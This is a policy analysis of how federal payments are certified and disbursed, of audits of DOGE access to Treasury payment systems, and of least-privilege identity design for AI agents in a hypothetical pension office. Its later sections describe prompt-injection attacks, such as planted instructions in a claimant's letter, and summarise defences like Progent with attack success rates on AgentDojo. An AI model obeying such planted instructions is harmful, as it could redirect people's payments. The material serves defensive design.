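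Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. On OMB's inventory form, agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether an independent review took place, but are not asked to include the review. The risk questions apply only to deployed high-impact uses. Agencies can also report some common uses collectively, including drafting documents and searching agency information, unless the use is high-impact. The inventory may therefore not show the public which records a search tool can open.

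Auditors have documented the growth in AI use more fully than they have tested compliance. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with less money and expertise, including those whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build the safeguards M-25-21 leaves to them.

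### Hiring tools and the "principal basis" test

In August 2026 OPM, the federal personnel office, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that these uses include evaluating applicants and checking files before a job offer. M-25-21 presumes that AI used as a principal basis for hiring decisions or pre-employment screening is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

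OPM reasons that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result. M-25-21 warns that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. OPM responds that the tool is exempt because the official's "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification", not because of oversight alone.

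That is sensible if the official really does the evaluation. A manager who reads all 12 applications and uses an AI summary to check her notes has made her own decision. But suppose 400 people apply, the tool recommends ten, and the manager reads only those ten files carefully. She has an independent reason for choosing the winner, but the tool's ranking was surely a principal basis for rejecting the other 390.

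OPM's reading is also circular, because it assumes that officials can catch the tool's mistakes but removes the requirements to test the tool and train those officials, which would help show whether they can. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being called high-impact. OPM is right that some agencies may have been too cautious, but it also reminded them that the high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, so applying the rules to tools that rank applicants would be a modest burden.

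The pension office could use the same argument. If its agent only recommended bank account changes and a clerk approved each one, the office might say that the clerk's review was the real basis for the decision. The VA could have said something similar about its contract script, since officials made the final decisions, although Lavingia wrote the script before M-25-21 existed. In either case, the classification would depend on how much checking people actually did, which an agency can easily overstate. A hiring tool that escapes the high-impact rules would still need a security authorization, because that requirement doesn't depend on the classification.

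### NIST's planned safeguards for AI agents

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue already applies to AI agents, but most of its safeguards were not written with them in mind. NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections from the catalogue with instructions for a particular kind of system. The overlays will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, single agents and groups of agents.

NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026 because Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order did not change documents that NIST had already published.

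In a January outline, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, last in the series. It planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026 and to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, the January outline was still the newest draft listed. The agent volume may therefore arrive well after agencies have put many agents into service.

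The sample text for predictive AI gives some idea of what the agent volume might add. It applies least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as to users, so each gets only the access it needs. NIST also proposes safeguards against data leaving the system, limits on where inputs may come from, and procedures for failing safely. Under similar instructions, assessors could check whether the pension agent has its own account and whether a claimant's letter can change its task.

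Agencies would apply the overlays as needed, and the January outline assumes a system rated moderate. An office whose payment system is rated high would have to add its own protections. Without waiting for NIST, the official authorizing the pension agent could also require separate credentials and a cap on account changes, because the existing catalogue includes least privilege.

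## How a federal payment is approved and who can stop it

Suppose the pension office switches on its agent, and the agent replaces the retired bus driver's bank account with a stranger's. No money moves until the office approves her next pension payment and the Treasury sends it. Several people and programs handle the payment along the way, and some can stop it. But each checks for particular kinds of error, and a payment with the right name and amount but the wrong account can pass most of these checks.

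### From the agency to the bank

The agency decides whom it owes and how much. A data entry operator at the agency then enters the payments in the Secure Payment System (SPS) as a schedule, a batch that goes out together. A certifying officer at the same agency examines the schedule and certifies that the payments are lawful and correct. The driver's pension might be one of 40,000 payments on the schedule.

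Domestic schedules next go to the Payment Automation Manager (PAM), which BFS runs. PAM checks that each schedule is in proper form, has a certification and adds up. It also screens for some kinds of improper payment and sorts the payments into groups. BFS then sends the files to the Federal Reserve, which moves the money, mostly by electronic transfer. In GAO's description of the chain, the last step is the Central Accounting Reporting System, which collects the data for the government's accounts. Its records can reveal a mistake only after the money has been sent.

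The Bureau of the Fiscal Service made 1.04 billion payments worth $5.34 trillion in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026, according to its *About Us* page. That is about 3.8 million payments a day, too many for people to read, so those in the approval chain mostly approve batches and rely on software to check the contents.

An agency can stop a payment by declining to certify it. After certification, withdrawing a schedule requires a request from an authorized agency official and agreement from a BFS official. Treasury OIG tested every schedule that agencies or BFS removed between December 2024 and mid-March 2025 and raised no finding about unauthorized removals.

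### Who certifies, who disburses and who repays

Under 31 U.S.C. 3325, Treasury's disbursing officials may pay only on a voucher certified by the head of the agency requesting the payment or by an employee whom the head has authorized in writing. Treasury's officials check the voucher's form, certification and arithmetic, but they don't re-examine the agency's decision that the payee is owed the money.

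Under 31 U.S.C. 3528, the certifying officer is responsible for the facts in the voucher, the computation and the legality of the payment. If an inaccurate certificate leads to an improper payment, the officer is personally liable to repay it. The head of GAO can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence.

This liability gives an officer a strong reason to refuse a doubtful payment, even when a superior wants it made. Congress created the duty, so an agency head can't waive it, but the head can authorize a more compliant officer to approve payments.

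The division of labor also affects how BFS measures success. In its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027, the bureau reports that it made 100 percent of payments in fiscal year 2025 "accurately and on time based on an agency-certified payment schedule". By this measure, a pension payment sent to the wrong person would count as accurate if that person's account was on the schedule.

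BFS and its auditors at Treasury OIG disagree about how far this division of responsibility excuses BFS. One agency that disburses its own money submitted six international payment schedules twice under the same schedule numbers and overpaid by nearly $300,000, which it recovered 38 days later. BFS said the agency should have checked before certifying. Treasury OIG agreed, but said BFS's system should also have rejected the repeated numbers, and BFS has promised to add that block. The auditors have the better argument, because the block is simple and an AI agent that resubmitted schedules after connection failures could make the same mistake many times.

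### Why one account should not do everything

An account that could create, certify and release a payment could send money to anyone. A clerk who can only create payment schedules could invent a contractor and enter an invoice, but she would still have to deceive or recruit the certifying officer. Separating the roles can also catch honest errors, since the second person may notice an extra zero.

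The Secure Payment System (SPS) has separate roles for data entry and certification. Treasury's Office of Inspector General sampled 158 domestic and international payment schedules. Where applicable, it checked that different people had created and certified each one, and it reported no findings on this point. The samples came from December 2024 and from mid-February to mid-March 2025, so they did not cover the days around January 31 when a DOGE team employee mistakenly had write access to SPS.

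Of 66 enrollment forms for these roles, BFS staff had approved 31 that were incomplete. Some lacked a training date or the signature of the person taking on the role. A missing signature matters for a certifying officer because the officer is supposed to acknowledge the job's responsibilities. BFS says it has since added two levels of supervisory review.

AI agents could defeat the separation of duties between the clerk and the certifying officer without breaking any of the software's rules. If both people gave their credentials to the same agent, SPS would record two people although one program had done both jobs. Using two agents would help less if both ran on the same model, because they might misread an invoice in the same way. No such case is on record at BFS. An agency could let an agent prepare schedules through an account that can only create them, and have a person with separate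 credentials certify them.

### Do Not Pay and the March 2025 order

Do Not Pay is a Treasury service that checks payees against sources such as death records, so that agencies can catch ineligible people before paying them. A 2019 law on payment integrity requires federal agencies to use it, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. Ideally, an agency runs the check when deciding whether to award a benefit or contract, well before it prepares a payment.

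On March 25, 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14249, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Treasury a larger role in checking payments. It calls for the Treasury and the agencies to verify payments before the certifying officer certifies them. The proposed criteria include whether the payee is alive, whether the taxpayer number is proper, and whether the bank account is open and belongs to the payee. In written testimony for the Treasury, Miskell (2026) described the new screening as a search for anomalies in individual payment files.

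Justin Marsico, the BFS official in charge, explained the procedure in CDO Magazine's *How the US Treasury Uses Data and Analytics to Prevent Fraud* (2026). If an agency submits 1,000 payments and one would go to a dead person without a legally appropriate reason, BFS processes the other 999 and returns that payment to the agency. The agency can then resubmit the payment and tell BFS that it is proper. The agency therefore makes the final decision, which is consistent with the statutes.

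Some payments to dead people are legitimate, including survivor benefits and funeral expenses for veterans. BFS therefore introduced the check with a few agencies at a time and recorded each agency's exceptions. The caution was sensible, since a bad rule in a live system could cut off income people live on.

The order also loosened some privacy procedures. It directed agencies to add a routine use that lets them send records to the Treasury to prevent fraud and improper payments. It also directed the Treasury to use a power Congress had already given it to waive the Privacy Act's matching agreements. The department that wants the data can therefore waive one of the safeguards.

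Trump also wanted fewer agencies to issue their own payments. In fiscal year 2024, agencies that did so made an estimated 181 million payments totaling over $1.5 trillion, about 22 percent of the dollars the government paid out. Moving those payments to BFS would subject them to the same checks as the payments BFS already makes, but a faulty screening rule there would affect more people.

By the end of fiscal year 2026, 99 percent of federal programs had access to Do Not Pay, up from about 4 percent a year earlier, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Treasury screened 2.3 billion records against its data that year, compared with 641 million the year before. Checks on who owns a bank account and whether a taxpayer number is present and correctly formatted became fully operational on September 30, 2026.

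The account check is the most likely to protect the driver, because it compares her name with the account owner's. The number check addresses a different weakness, invalid taxpayer numbers. Treasury OIG reviewed two months of payments and found more than 560,000, worth about $23 billion, with clearly invalid numbers, such as nine identical digits. Nearly all came from the Internal Revenue Service. The auditors could not tell how many were improper, but BFS needs valid numbers to find payees who owe the government money. A format check would catch nine identical digits but not another person's valid number.

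### What the Treasury's screening has caught

The U.S. Treasury announced in *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* that it had screened 885 million payments and returned more than 4,900, worth about $99 million. By October, it had screened 1.1 billion payments and returned about 13,500 (roughly one in 80,000), worth $175 million. The $175 million may overstate the savings, because agencies can resubmit payments that turn out to be proper.

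GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports an estimated $186 billion in improper federal payments in fiscal year 2025, across 64 programs at 15 agencies. A payment is improper if the agency should not have made it or paid the wrong amount, so the category includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. About 82 percent of the total was overpayments. According to GAO, the estimate rose by $24 billion from the year before largely because some programs reported figures they had not reported previously.

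The payments returned in the death screening equal only about 0.1 percent of that estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because many improper payments have causes that a check at the last step cannot detect. If the pension office calculated the driver's pension from the wrong work history, the payment would still go to a living person's own bank account. Treasury officials acknowledge that data does not exist for many causes of improper payments, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments*.

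The Treasury uses machine learning, a form of AI that finds patterns in data, to match records and flag possible fraud. In October 2024 it announced that it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal year 2024, partly with these tools, up from $652.7 million the year before (Government Executive, 2024). Gizmodo's *US Treasury Says AI Tools Prevented $1 Billion of Fraud in 2024* attributes $1 billion of that total, from check fraud, to AI.

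The totals for fiscal year 2025 are larger, but they don't separate the contribution of AI from that of better data or ordinary matching. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service budget document reports that the bureau prevented or recovered 1.2 million improper payments worth $11.5 billion, although a table in the same document lists the detailed counts as pending. The bureau's *Do Not Pay* page gives $11.7 billion, which also includes detected payments.

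Better data can pay for itself without sophisticated software. According to GAO, the Treasury reported that access to Social Security's full death records helped it identify and prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in 2024, at a cost of $4.6 million. Congress made that access permanent in February 2026.

### How many sound payments a screening tool would hold

Suppose an AI tool screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 5,000 are improper. It catches 90 percent of the improper payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper ones. These figures are assumed, not measurements of any Treasury tool.

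| | Improper payments | Sound payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31 percent of the flagged payments are improper. Proper payments are so much more common that flagging a small share of them by mistake produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the improper ones. If the agency holds every payment the tool flags, 9,950 people or businesses wait for money they are owed. At ten minutes per payment, checking the flags would take one person about 300 eight-hour days.

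Catching more improper payments would barely change the proportion of the tool's flags that are correct. If it caught 99 percent of improper payments, a third of its flags would be correct. Reducing the share of sound payments it flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help far more. The tool would then hold only 995 sound payments, and 82 percent of its flags would be correct. At the 1 percent rate, a tool applied to every payment BFS made in fiscal year 2025 would hold about 13 million sound payments.

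The Treasury's death screening is evidently much more selective than this example. Even if all 13,500 of its returns had been mistakes, it would have wrongly stopped only about one payment in 80,000. A tool that looked for vague patterns of suspicious behavior would probably flag more legitimate payments than one that checked for a recorded death.

An agency doesn't have to treat every flagged payment the same way. Holding a large transfer to a new contractor makes sense if the money would be hard to recover. It may be better to pay a monthly pension on time and investigate before the next payment, because the recipient may need the money for rent.

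### Flagging foreign aid payments for the State Department

A payment can also be flagged when nobody suspects an error. GAO reports that in early 2025 the Treasury approved a DOGE team project to identify and flag foreign aid payments for State Department review. Trump had ordered a reevaluation of foreign aid, and officials said the team would help agencies identify payments that the order might affect. The team requested access to BFS systems partly for this work.

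The project used the payment system to carry out policy. Even if a payment to an aid contractor had a valid certificate, a living payee and the right amount, it could still need review because the administration was reconsidering the program. No AI tool is known to have been involved.

The administration had a practical reason to act at the Treasury stage. The Treasury can see payments from many agencies, and holding money is easier than recovering it from a contractor overseas. But the certifying officer has already addressed whether a payment is lawful, and the disbursing official's statutory checks do not include whether it fits current policy. Congress has also restricted the executive branch's power to withhold appropriated money, so a long hold could itself be unlawful.

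The liability rules offer little protection against a wrongful hold. An officer who certifies an illegal payment may have to repay it, but section 3528 imposes no matching penalty on an official who delays a lawful one. A contractor may be able to claim interest or sue, but these remedies are slow for a business that needs the money to pay its staff.

AI would make this kind of selection easier. Since February 15, 2025, BFS has required agencies to attach an account code to each payment showing which fund it comes from. The codes help accountants trace money, but they would also help an AI tool find every payment from one program. Other labels are less reliable. Treasury OIG found that the payment type differed between SPS and PAM in 8 of 77 sampled cases. Some payments were marked "vendor" in one system and "miscellaneous" in the other. BFS officials considered the differences immaterial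 because they don't affect who gets paid, but a tool that used those labels to choose which payments to hold could hold the wrong ones.

### Where AI could enter the chain

The risk from an AI tool depends greatly on the step at which an agency uses it. The entries below are inferences from legal duties and system design.

| Step | Possible error or misuse | Who might notice | Who would be liable |
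|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The tool treats a living pensioner as dead, or misses a false claim | The agency, when BFS returns the payment; a missed claim may stay hidden until an audit | The certifying officer, for an improper payment that goes out |
| Flagging | An official changes the criteria to single out a disfavored program | Staff who can see the criteria, or payees if delays follow | The agency, if a court finds the selection unlawful |
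| Holding | The tool stops thousands of sound payments | Payees, usually within days | The agency, which may owe interest to contractors; no official under section 3528 |
| Certifying | An agent approves a schedule containing false invoices | The certifying officer, if she checks; PAM catches only some errors | The certifying officer |
| Releasing | An agent sends a payment that nobody certified, or changes the amount | BFS or the agency, when comparing payments with certified schedules | Treasury's disbursing official |

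A payment held by mistake is likely to come to light sooner than one certified or released by mistake. Payees quickly notice missing money, but someone who receives money in error may keep quiet, so the government depends more on its own staff to catch those errors. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service (BFS) budgeted for the equivalent of 329 full-time employees on disbursements in fiscal year 2026, down from 496 the year before, and says that staff reductions have increased operational risk.

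Certifying is the hardest step to hand over to an agent. The law requires the agency's head or an authorized officer or employee to do it, and software is none of these. An agent also has no money to repay a loss. More likely, an agent would review 40,000 pensions and recommend approval, and the officer would then click the button to certify them. She would still be liable if the driver's money went to a stranger.

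The officer's relief from liability would depend on whether relying on the agent counted as reasonable diligence. She would have a decent case if the agency had tested the tool, she had examined a sample and the bank account check had found nothing wrong. Her case would be much weaker if she had approved the whole schedule in 30 seconds. Most officers could not repay a $20 million error, so personal liability is useful mainly because it makes them careful before the money goes out.

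## Giving people and AI agents only the access they need

A certifying officer sees the driver's payment only after someone has entered it. An agent can change her bank details only if the user account it uses has permission to do so. Under least privilege, that user account would have only the permissions the agent's task requires and would lose them when the task ends. In early 2025, BFS had trouble following its own access procedures for a single new employee, and AI agents will make those procedures harder to apply.

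### From request to removal

Someone who needs access to a government database normally submits a request specifying the system and the level of access. At BFS, the request goes into a ticketing tool, and the managers and security officers responsible for the system approve or reject it. If they approve it, an administrator creates the account and gives it a role, a named bundle of permissions such as "read-only". Roles save the administrator from choosing permissions one by one, but everyone with a given role gets every permission in the bundle.

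Someone should check periodically whether each person still needs the account, and an administrator should close it when the person leaves. BFS allows two business days to close the account.

Periodic reviews are easy to neglect because nothing visibly breaks when staff skip them. In a separate audit, Treasury OIG (2026) found that staff were supposed to review the most powerful accounts on FARS, a departmental system, every month, but did not complete a review for fiscal year 2025 until September 25, five days before the year ended. The accounts included service accounts, which programs use instead of people. An AI agent would often have one. No resignation or job change would prompt someone to update the agent's permissions, so a missed review could leave outdated ones in place indefinitely.

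### An audit of access to the payment systems

GAO's April 2026 audit shows how these steps worked for the Treasury's DOGE team between January 20 and April 11, 2025. The auditors chose 15 safeguards from NIST's catalogue, then dropped one covering remote work sites because BFS could not show whether it applied. They checked the other 14 against request tickets, account settings, activity logs, training records and BFS's forensic examination of a laptop.

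The tests covered only one person, because the other team member had no account and instead looked over colleagues' shoulders. The audit does not name the employee with the account, but Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* says the details match public reporting on Marko Elez.

| Area | Fully met | Partly met | Not met | Did not apply |
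|---|---|---|---|---|
| System access | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| System integrity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The failures were more concentrated than they look from the total. One emailed payment file exposed the weaknesses behind all three partial marks outside system access. The access failures were more varied, and BFS fully met none of the five safeguards in that area.

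Even the access BFS meant to give was broad. The employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems, two of which contained personal data, and could read copies of the source code for three systems. The five access safeguards covered screening, training, signatures, following the approved request, and departure. They did not directly test whether the DOGE team's projects needed all that data. One project was to flag foreign aid payments, and it presumably did not require the records of pensioners and people owed tax refunds. BFS could therefore have met all five safeguards and still given the employee too much access.

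DOGE associates testified in court that pushing for high-level access was "operating procedure", according to Government Executive.

### The mistaken write access

The request for access to the Secure Payment System (SPS) switched between "read-only" and "read/write" in comments on the ticket. BFS officials said the employee should have had read-only access, but the last entry before approval was "read/write". On January 31, the administrator set up the account with read/write access, and staff corrected it the next day.

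The administrator had therefore followed the most recent entry. GAO recommended that BFS verify that the access it grants matches what the authorizing official approved. That check would catch an administrator who clicked the wrong option, but it might have missed this mistake, because the checker could also have relied on the most recent entry. A clearer ticket would have a single field for the access level that nobody could change after approval.

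The employee apparently had no chance to use the write access. Officials said BFS first supplied login details on February 5, during a guided walkthrough, and the auditors found no changes to the data. Treasury OIG relied on that date when it decided not to count the error as a finding. GAO treated the error as a weakness. GAO's view is more convincing because BFS had no process for verifying new accounts, and the system was protected only because the login details happened to arrive late. An AI agent might get working credentials as soon as its account is created, without the five-day delay.

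Write access would have let the employee alter or delete payment data in SPS. But it did not make the employee a certifying officer, and the employee's account in the Payment Automation Manager (PAM) was read-only, so the employee could not have created a payment and sent it to a bank through the normal steps. If the employee had raised a payment's amount before certification, the certifying officer might have noticed, though one altered payment among 40,000 is easy to miss.

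A change made directly to the database after certification is harder to judge. PAM's check of a schedule's arithmetic might expose an altered amount, but neither audit reports a test of this. Deleting a schedule would have been simpler and could have delayed thousands of payments without stealing any money.

### Screening, training, signatures and departure

The Treasury classified the employee's position as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It granted the employee an interim security clearance after checking their fingerprints and reviewing their questionnaire, before a full background investigation. BFS policy had no rule on how much of the screening had to be complete before someone could open payment data.

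The employee also never completed the required security training. BFS said this was acceptable because its policy allowed 60 days to complete it, and the employee left 16 days after being appointed. Under that policy, a new employee could read payment records for two months before being trained to protect them. BFS officials said they had briefed the employee in person, but they kept no record of the topics covered.

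The employee had a laptop but had not signed BFS's rules of behavior. Security officials assumed the employee had signed, because staff normally do so before getting a laptop. When BFS noticed and asked for a signature, the employee resigned the same day.

BFS closed the accounts that day, well within its deadline. But nobody held an exit interview or had the employee sign an acknowledgment of the duty to protect the data after leaving. BFS considered both steps the Treasury's job, and the Treasury agreed but didn't do them. Neither tried to contact the employee afterward.

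An AI agent can't make a binding promise or give an exit interview, so an agency would need substitutes. It could test the agent before connecting it to live data and have a named employee accept responsibility for it. As with the rules of behavior, the agency would have to verify that both steps had happened before granting access. It could then delete the agent's credentials and stored files when retiring it.

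### The inspector general's audit and the open recommendations

Treasury OIG was more favorable in its June 2026 audit and called BFS's controls "generally adequate". It examined 20 people who had access to BFS payment systems between October 2024 and February 2025, and found that BFS had followed its procedures for 19. The exception appears to be the same DOGE team employee, who did not go through the usual onboarding.

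This largely explains the difference between the audits. GAO looked closely at the person who bypassed the normal process, while the inspector general mostly looked at people who went through it. The results suggest that BFS handles routine cases well but struggles with unusual ones brought in by senior officials, and an urgently needed AI agent would also be an unusual case.

Treasury OIG also found that BFS had no written procedure for changing a user's access to the PAM database. BFS relied on staff to know the steps, which was risky because PAM handles most federal payments. BFS says it has since moved the database to a newer system and adopted a written procedure for all its databases. It agreed with the aims of all nine OIG recommendations, but the auditors had not verified its fixes.

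BFS was less receptive to the six recommendations from GAO:

| Recommendation | BFS's response |
|---|---|
| Define the screening needed for broad access to payment data | Took no position; said Treasury policy already sets the requirements |
| Require training before broad access | Agreed |
| Verify that employees have signed the security rules before access | Took no position; said the Treasury now has a process |
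| Verify that the access granted matches the level approved | Agreed |
| Arrange exit interviews and signatures for people who leave suddenly, including this employee | Took no position; said its exit procedures don't cover Treasury staff |
| Block or review emails that send unencrypted payment data outside the agency | Agreed |

BFS's objection about exit interviews is weak because its written procedures don't distinguish between its own staff and other Treasury employees. In its response to the inspector general, BFS also promised to apply its rules of behavior to everyone who uses its data, regardless of who employs them.

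As of September 2026, BFS had implemented none of the six, according to GAO. The auditors are preparing a second report on other Treasury systems and on access to BFS systems after April 11, 2025.

### Choosing an identity for an AI agent

A pension office could let its agents share a service account, give them a clerk's credentials, or give each agent its own identity. The choice determines what an agent can access and whose name appears in the log.

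| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Name in the log | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The shared account | Someone changes the key, which interrupts every program using it |
| Delegated credentials | Up to everything the clerk can reach | Usually the clerk | The clerk changes her password or withdraws permission |
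| Separate identity with short-lived tokens | What the token for the current task lists | The agent, linked to the clerk | The token expires |

Programs often connect to a service through an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The keys also tend to allow broad access to the service, with no way to limit it to particular actions.

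Lending an AI agent a clerk's credentials at least limits it to what the clerk is allowed to do. According to the post, this practice has quickly become common, although security staff have told people for decades not to share passwords.

Under the third arrangement, the agent has its own identifier, which the office links to the clerk who assigned the task. A separate service gives the agent a token, a digital pass that lists what the agent may do and expires after, say, 15 minutes. The clerk still delegates authority, but only as much as the task requires. The service can also tie the token to a cryptographic key that only the agent holds, so a copied token is useless without the key.

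NIST points out that much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password, and SPIFFE gives programs identities that other systems can verify. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They recommended giving each agent a verified identity and short-lived credentials, according to CyberScoop. They also warned against giving agents broad access to sensitive data and advised starting with low-risk tasks, TechInformed reports.

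### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products, is planning a project on agent identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose testing how organizations can distinguish agents from people, limit delegated rights, and link each action to the agent that took it and the person responsible. The project would cover agents that an organization runs itself, such as the pension office's own agent, but not unknown agents from outside, such as one that a pensioner used to file her claim.

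The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts feedback there on a rolling basis. The center wants to eventually publish a practice guide with detailed instructions but has not yet done so.

Booth and colleagues asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The question is easier to answer for some kinds of work than for others.

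### The overlap of the clerk's rights and the task's needs

An agent should be able to do something only if the person it works for is allowed to do it and the current task requires it.

Suppose the driver moves house and writes to the pension office. A clerk who handles 40,000 claims asks an agent to update the address. The claims table has a row for each pensioner and a column, or field, for each kind of information.

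| Data | Clerk's rights | Task's needs | Agent's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims table: name and claim number | Read, 40,000 rows | Read, driver's row | Read, driver's row |
| Claims table: address | Read and change, 40,000 rows | Read and change, driver's row | Read and change, driver's row |
| Claims table: bank account | Read and change, 40,000 rows | None | None |
| Earnings table | Read, 40,000 rows | None | None |
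| Tax agency's address file | None | Read, driver's row, to confirm the move | None |

If the claims table has 30 fields, the clerk can reach 1.2 million values in it. The agent can read only three of those values and change one of the three. It can't change the driver's bank account, even if her letter contains planted instructions to do so.

The last row of the table shows why the clerk's rights matter as well as the task's needs. Checking the tax agency's file might be useful, but the clerk has no right to open it. If the agent's access depended only on the task's needs, she could see tax data just by giving the agent a task that seemed to require it.

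*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that least privilege has several levels. The office can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may use each one, what it may enter, and how much data comes back. For instance, a search by surname might return claim numbers instead of full records. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, that agent should get only the access its part requires.

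Even with these limits, the agent can make mistakes. It could enter the wrong house number in the right row, or redirect the driver's mail to a thief because of a forged letter, since both require only permission to change her address.

### Deciding what a task needs

A person or an AI model has to work out which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested an AI model on this using 600 tasks at a fictional company, each listed with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. A small language model trained on 500 of the tasks then predicted the permissions for the other 100.

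Noyan weighted each permission by risk and measured how much exposure fell compared with giving agents every permission. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure. Adding the model's judgment about each task increased the reduction to 84.4 percent. The gap is a good argument for setting permissions by task, since a role must cover everything someone in the job might do.

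The 84.4 percent overstates how well the system works, though, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. The system removed at least one needed permission in about 21 percent of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that this should happen in fewer than 10 percent if the system was to be used to block actions, so it did not meet the standard. A larger general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions in only 11 percent of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model. The unneeded permission that the small model granted most often was reading a database, which is worrying for an agency whose main concern is protecting one.

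Newer models may do better, but a task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for programs using their services. About 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft's Graph interface had more than one smallest set, each allowing different actions, compared with 3.2 percent for Google. Similarly, to tell the driver when her next payment is due, an agent might need either her claim record or the payment schedule. The claim record reveals more about her, while the schedule lists other people, so someone has to decide which exposure is worse.

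A government office can avoid much of this difficulty when its work is repetitive. The pension office could write one list of permissions for address changes, another for bank account changes and another for reported deaths, and have people check each list once. The agent would get the appropriate list with the claim number filled in. This works less well when an investigator asks an agent to find out why payments in one city have doubled, because the access the agent needs next depends on what it finds.

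### Enforcing permissions outside the model

An instruction such as "open only the driver's file" does not limit which files the model can open. The model may misinterpret it, or planted text may cause the model to ignore it. The restriction has to operate outside the model, in the database or in a program that checks each request before passing it on.

Shi, He and colleagues built a program of this kind in *Progent* (2025). Its rules specify which tools an agent may use and what it may enter in them. For the driver's move, a rule could let the agent use the address tool only with her claim number. The program blocks any request that matches no rule and returns the reason, so the agent can try another approach.

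A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Separate software based on formal logic checks whether an update would let the agent do anything new. Updates that only tighten the rules take effect automatically, but any update that adds a permission needs approval. For example, if the driver's letter also included a request for a new bank account, adding the bank account tool would need approval. Even if the model drafting the rules were fooled, it couldn't widen the agent's access by itself.

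The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which the material that agents read contains planted instructions. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though every request for more access was approved automatically. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools that looked much like legitimate ones. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

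Those main results used GPT-4o, an old model, and some newer models resist the same attacks. In a small test described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of the attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded against two current models, even without extra protection. An outside permission check blocked seven requests that would have served the attacker, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 100 to 80 percent because it stopped a legitimate payment to a new payee.

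The pension office would have the same problem, because whenever a pensioner changes bank accounts, the office has to pay an account it hasn't paid before. A rule that allowed payments only to known accounts would block these pensioners as well as thieves. Confirming who owns the new account would be more useful.

Outside checks are still useful even if today's models are hard to fool, because an agency may switch models and attackers will look for methods that the benchmarks don't include. More than one design also seems to work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared a different permission system with Progent on AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded against either. While under attack, agents using either system completed about 59 percent of banking tasks and 87 to 88 percent of office tasks. The permission checks may not have caused all the failures, but an agency would need to find out how many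 they did cause before relying on such a system for pensions.

The core of the operating system can also perform the check. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running an agent in a compartment that this core controls, with connections only to the functions the agent's task needs. An agent in such a compartment couldn't reach the claims database by connecting through a different program.

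Outside checks have limits too. Progent examines requests to use tools, so it doesn't prevent an agent from giving a clerk false advice in a written answer. It also doesn't cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, which might be the only way to use an old government system. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) also points out that an allowed action may rest on outdated information. For example, an agent allowed to change the driver's address may be working from a letter she has since corrected.

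### Limits on speed and volume

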